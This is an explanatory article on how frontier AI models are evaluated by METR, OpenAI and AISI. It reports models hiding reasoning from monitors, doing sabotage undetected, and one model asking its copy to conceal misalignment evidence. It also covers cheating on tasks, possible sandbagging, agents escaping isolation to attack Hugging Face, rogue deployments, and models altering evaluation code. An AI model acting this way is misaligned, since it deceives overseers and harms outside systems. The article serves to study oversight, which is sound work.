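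OpenAI revised this part of the card six days after publishing it, to stress that it measures only metagaming that a model puts into words. The figures exclude cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. A falling rate could therefore mean that a model thinks less about its graders or that it just writes less about them. thezvi believes GPT-6 Astra was already aware of tests "silently".

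If a model knows it is being tested, how much that matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a capability test, the model's awareness does no harm unless it has some reason to do badly. In a propensity test, good behaviour from a model that can tell it is being watched may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Evaluators can read it, or have another model read it, to find out why an agent did something. When an agent fails a task, its reasoning may show whether it was confused or wasn't trying.

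This depends on the model writing down what drives its behaviour, and developers can easily spoil that. If a company punished a model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought for this reason.

Even without such training, the method seems to be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage, it could do so without the internal monitors noticing. OpenAI has seen no evidence that its models hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitoring should still catch a long and complicated plot. But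 Astra evaded monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, so the limit may not hold for long.

Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI shared, a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

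This reasoning has the awkward consequence that an agent's good behaviour can be more worrying than its bad behaviour. To apply it, evaluators need to know something about how the behaviour changed. If the developer fixed the tasks that rewarded cheating, a decline in cheating is probably real. If the developer trained the model on examples that its monitors had caught, the decline may only show that the model learned what the monitors catch. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

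METR is also trying to measure how well monitoring works. In a progress report, METR (2025) set out to find scaling laws that predict how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale. Such laws would help evaluators judge how much to trust a clean monitoring record for each new generation of models.

### What developers tell evaluators

Outside evaluators can't observe a model's training, so they ask the developer about it. Before testing Sol, METR received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about key risk claims. In November 2025, METR had judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved no risky changes to "affordances, architectures or training incentives". An outsider can't check a model's training incentives by running it on tasks, so such a judgement rests partly on the developer's word.

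Written answers have some value because they commit a developer to a definite claim, and a false one could embarrass it if staff or investigators later contradicted it. But a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know, and it may not know that its model is sandbagging.

METR's independence as an evaluator is also limited. OpenAI's staff had to approve its post on Sol, as they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

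The terms were similar for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR evaluated whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend).

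METR got much further in its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Tests on a finished model could hardly have supported a conclusion about what agents can get away with inside a particular company. This kind of access takes a lot of skilled labour, however, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

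### Comparison with ordinary use

If a model behaves differently in tests, evaluators can make the test look like ordinary use or build it from records of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the second approach, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. A program then checked the new replies for violations of OpenAI's rules. Because real people started these conversations, they contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test.

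The method predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the rule on harassment. To check the method's accuracy, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and compared the violation rate with that of the originals. The median error was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between 7.2 and 10.3 in 100,000, which is precise enough to tell whether a new model is much worse than the old one. The errors were larger for rarer violations, and the method can't forecast what people will do with a new model that they never tried with the old one.

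Agents are harder to simulate because each action changes what happens next, but OpenAI has run simulations on its staff's coding work. On more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This suggests that Astra behaves better, and this many realistic tasks are better evidence than a few invented scenarios. But OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

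Deployment simulation mainly tests propensity. It can't show the most a model could do, because few ordinary jobs require that much. It might still expose sandbagging if an agent failed a job in a test but easily did it for a user.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

All of these methods assume that the agent stays in its task environment. A test isn't valid if the agent can reach the answers, the scoring program or outside help, and it isn't safe if the agent can reach anyone else's computers. The same barriers often prevent both, so a model that is good at getting around a test's rules may also be good at escaping the test environment.

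In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Business Standard reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and, over several days, coordinated an attack that hundreds of them eventually joined. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. Anthropic also reported that its models had reached real systems during evaluations.

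These incidents are a warning about capability tests in particular. Evaluators running a hacking test may switch off the safeguards in the version customers use, to see the agent's full ability. The more capable the model, the more the test's safety depends on isolating it from outside systems, and evaluators can't know how capable it is before they test it.

OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and evaluations. It reported tightening them again, including containment, when it realised that GPT-6.2 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, and monitoring of every run, including the model's reasoning. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop a run. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and their use is restricted at first. OpenAI paused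 work that did not meet the new rules.

Models like these can do damage while the company is still testing them, so they have to meet some safety conditions before the main tests begin.

OpenAI also built a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it was allowed to attack. Without the safeguards customers get, Sol did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. Later that month, however, AISI found that in AISI's own simulations, Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right because they come from different scenarios, but they show that a perfect score on one such test doesn't carry over to another. OpenAI has added a similar caution to its system card, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish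 reliability across settings".

Stricter isolation can make a test less accurate. Programmers and hackers normally use the internet, and an agent tested without it may do worse than it would in real use. An environment with no outside connection may also be easier to recognise as a test. Evaluators can copy parts of the internet into the environment, but this takes work and the copy will always be incomplete.

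Isolation also doesn't protect a test from agents that help to build it. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI considers the possibility that a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results in ways that look like ordinary work. If such changes got past automated checks and human review, they could distort the safety tests of later models.
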